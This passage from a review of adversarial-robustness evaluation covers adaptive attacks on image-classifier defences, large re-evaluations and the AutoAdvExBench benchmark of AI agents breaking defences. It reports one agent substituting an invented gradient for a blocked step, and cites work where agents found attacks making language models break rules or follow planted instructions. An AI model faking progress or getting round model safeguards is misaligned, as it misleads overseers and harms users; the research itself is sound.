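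If a defence uses a new output layer, replacing it with a plain linear readout removes the part that may be hiding the gradient, so an attack could pass the test and still fail on the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore kept the same kind of head where they could. For Verma and Swami's code, they trained a group of two-class readouts, and for Pang and colleagues' fixed centres, they assigned one centre to the planted example and another to the rest. They expect the test to be hard or impossible to adapt to some heads, such as generative classifiers.

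Defences that reject inputs need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example must be one that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so the second version reverses the detector's decision and requires an example that it would normally reject. The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that also imitated the features of ordinary images scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

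### Two broad re-evaluations

By 2020, two groups had tested enough published defences to show how common such mistakes were. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models without adjusting it to any of them. All but one had lower robust accuracy than reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. All nine randomised models also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

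The most robust models on CIFAR-10 all used some form of adversarial training. Several defences whose designers had claimed record robustness turned out to be less robust than Madry and colleagues' 2018 network.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and designed an attack for each. Nearly all of the defences' designers had tested against adaptive attacks, which hardly any designers did in 2017. Every defence still lost much of its claimed accuracy, and the successful attacks used only known techniques. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

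The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence if it is differentiable, and otherwise targeting the one or two parts that matter. They also insist that the loss be consistent, so that a higher value always means a better attack. The Lipschitz penalty that Khan and colleagues first included in their attack breaks this rule. When designers combine a new layer with adversarial training, the attack used in training must also be strong, as thermometer encoding showed.

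One of the thirteen defences shows how much the choice of an attack's objective matters. It adds noise to an image and rejects it if the gaps between the logits change more than usual. It can detect PGD examples because their gaps are unusually wide, and Carlini-Wagner examples because they lie so close to the boundary that noise easily changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the logits of an ordinary image from another class, much as Rozsa and colleagues had done against OpenMax. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%. The designers had also averaged over noise, but with the usual PGD loss, and most of their attacks had failed.

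Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's position, since they propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test. In practice, researchers often treat AutoAttack as the standard, and a table in *Auto-ART* (2026) still labels it "Gold standard". It is a poor standard for defences with an unusual output layer or a random input layer, because these are the cases where a fixed set of attacks is most likely to miss a weakness.

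### AI agents as attackers

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents, language models that can run code and act on the results, can automate attacks that a fixed program cannot. Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers for defences with public code, chose 211 varied ones and got 46 to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter them, and must return the altered images. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

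The benchmark's agent works in four stages: run the defended network, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best model on real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, a final success rate of 21%. Many failures came from ordinary programming trouble, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow. Others came from problems that human evaluators also face. In one case, the agent replaced a blocked step with an invented gradient unrelated to the classification.

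Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. In the version published later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, and that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

These scores probably understate what current agents can do. As of March 2026, the project's public log page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that repeatedly revised attack code found white-box methods that beat more than 30 existing ones at making language models break their rules or follow planted instructions. Similar gains seem likely against image defences, because there too the agent has a score to improve at every step once the code runs.

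### What a test can establish

Even a careful evaluation only lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which contains a widely used checklist, warns that a completely ineffective defence may satisfy every item on it. Passing Zimmermann and colleagues' test is necessary but not sufficient, because the planted example may be easier to find than the real ones. Attack software is another source of error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tests still use unverified implementations and unequal amounts of computation, and ranks implementations by how close each comes to the best possible attack.

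Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. An error in the proof leaves the theorem unsupported but doesn't make it false. Similarly, if a designer's attack fails the test, the designer hasn't shown that the defence works, but showing that it doesn't work still requires adversarial examples.

Breaking a defence also does not refute the idea behind it. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness. Pang and colleagues' class centres failed because the extractor amplified small changes, but the distance to the boundary still matters if that amplification is limited. The failure of thermometer encoding likewise did not settle whether near-linearity causes adversarial examples.

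Testing whether a particular layer makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial attack requires changing only that layer. For the output layer, this means attaching several heads to the same frozen feature extractor, giving each head equal further training, and attacking each head through the decision rule it actually uses. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Wang met all of these conditions.
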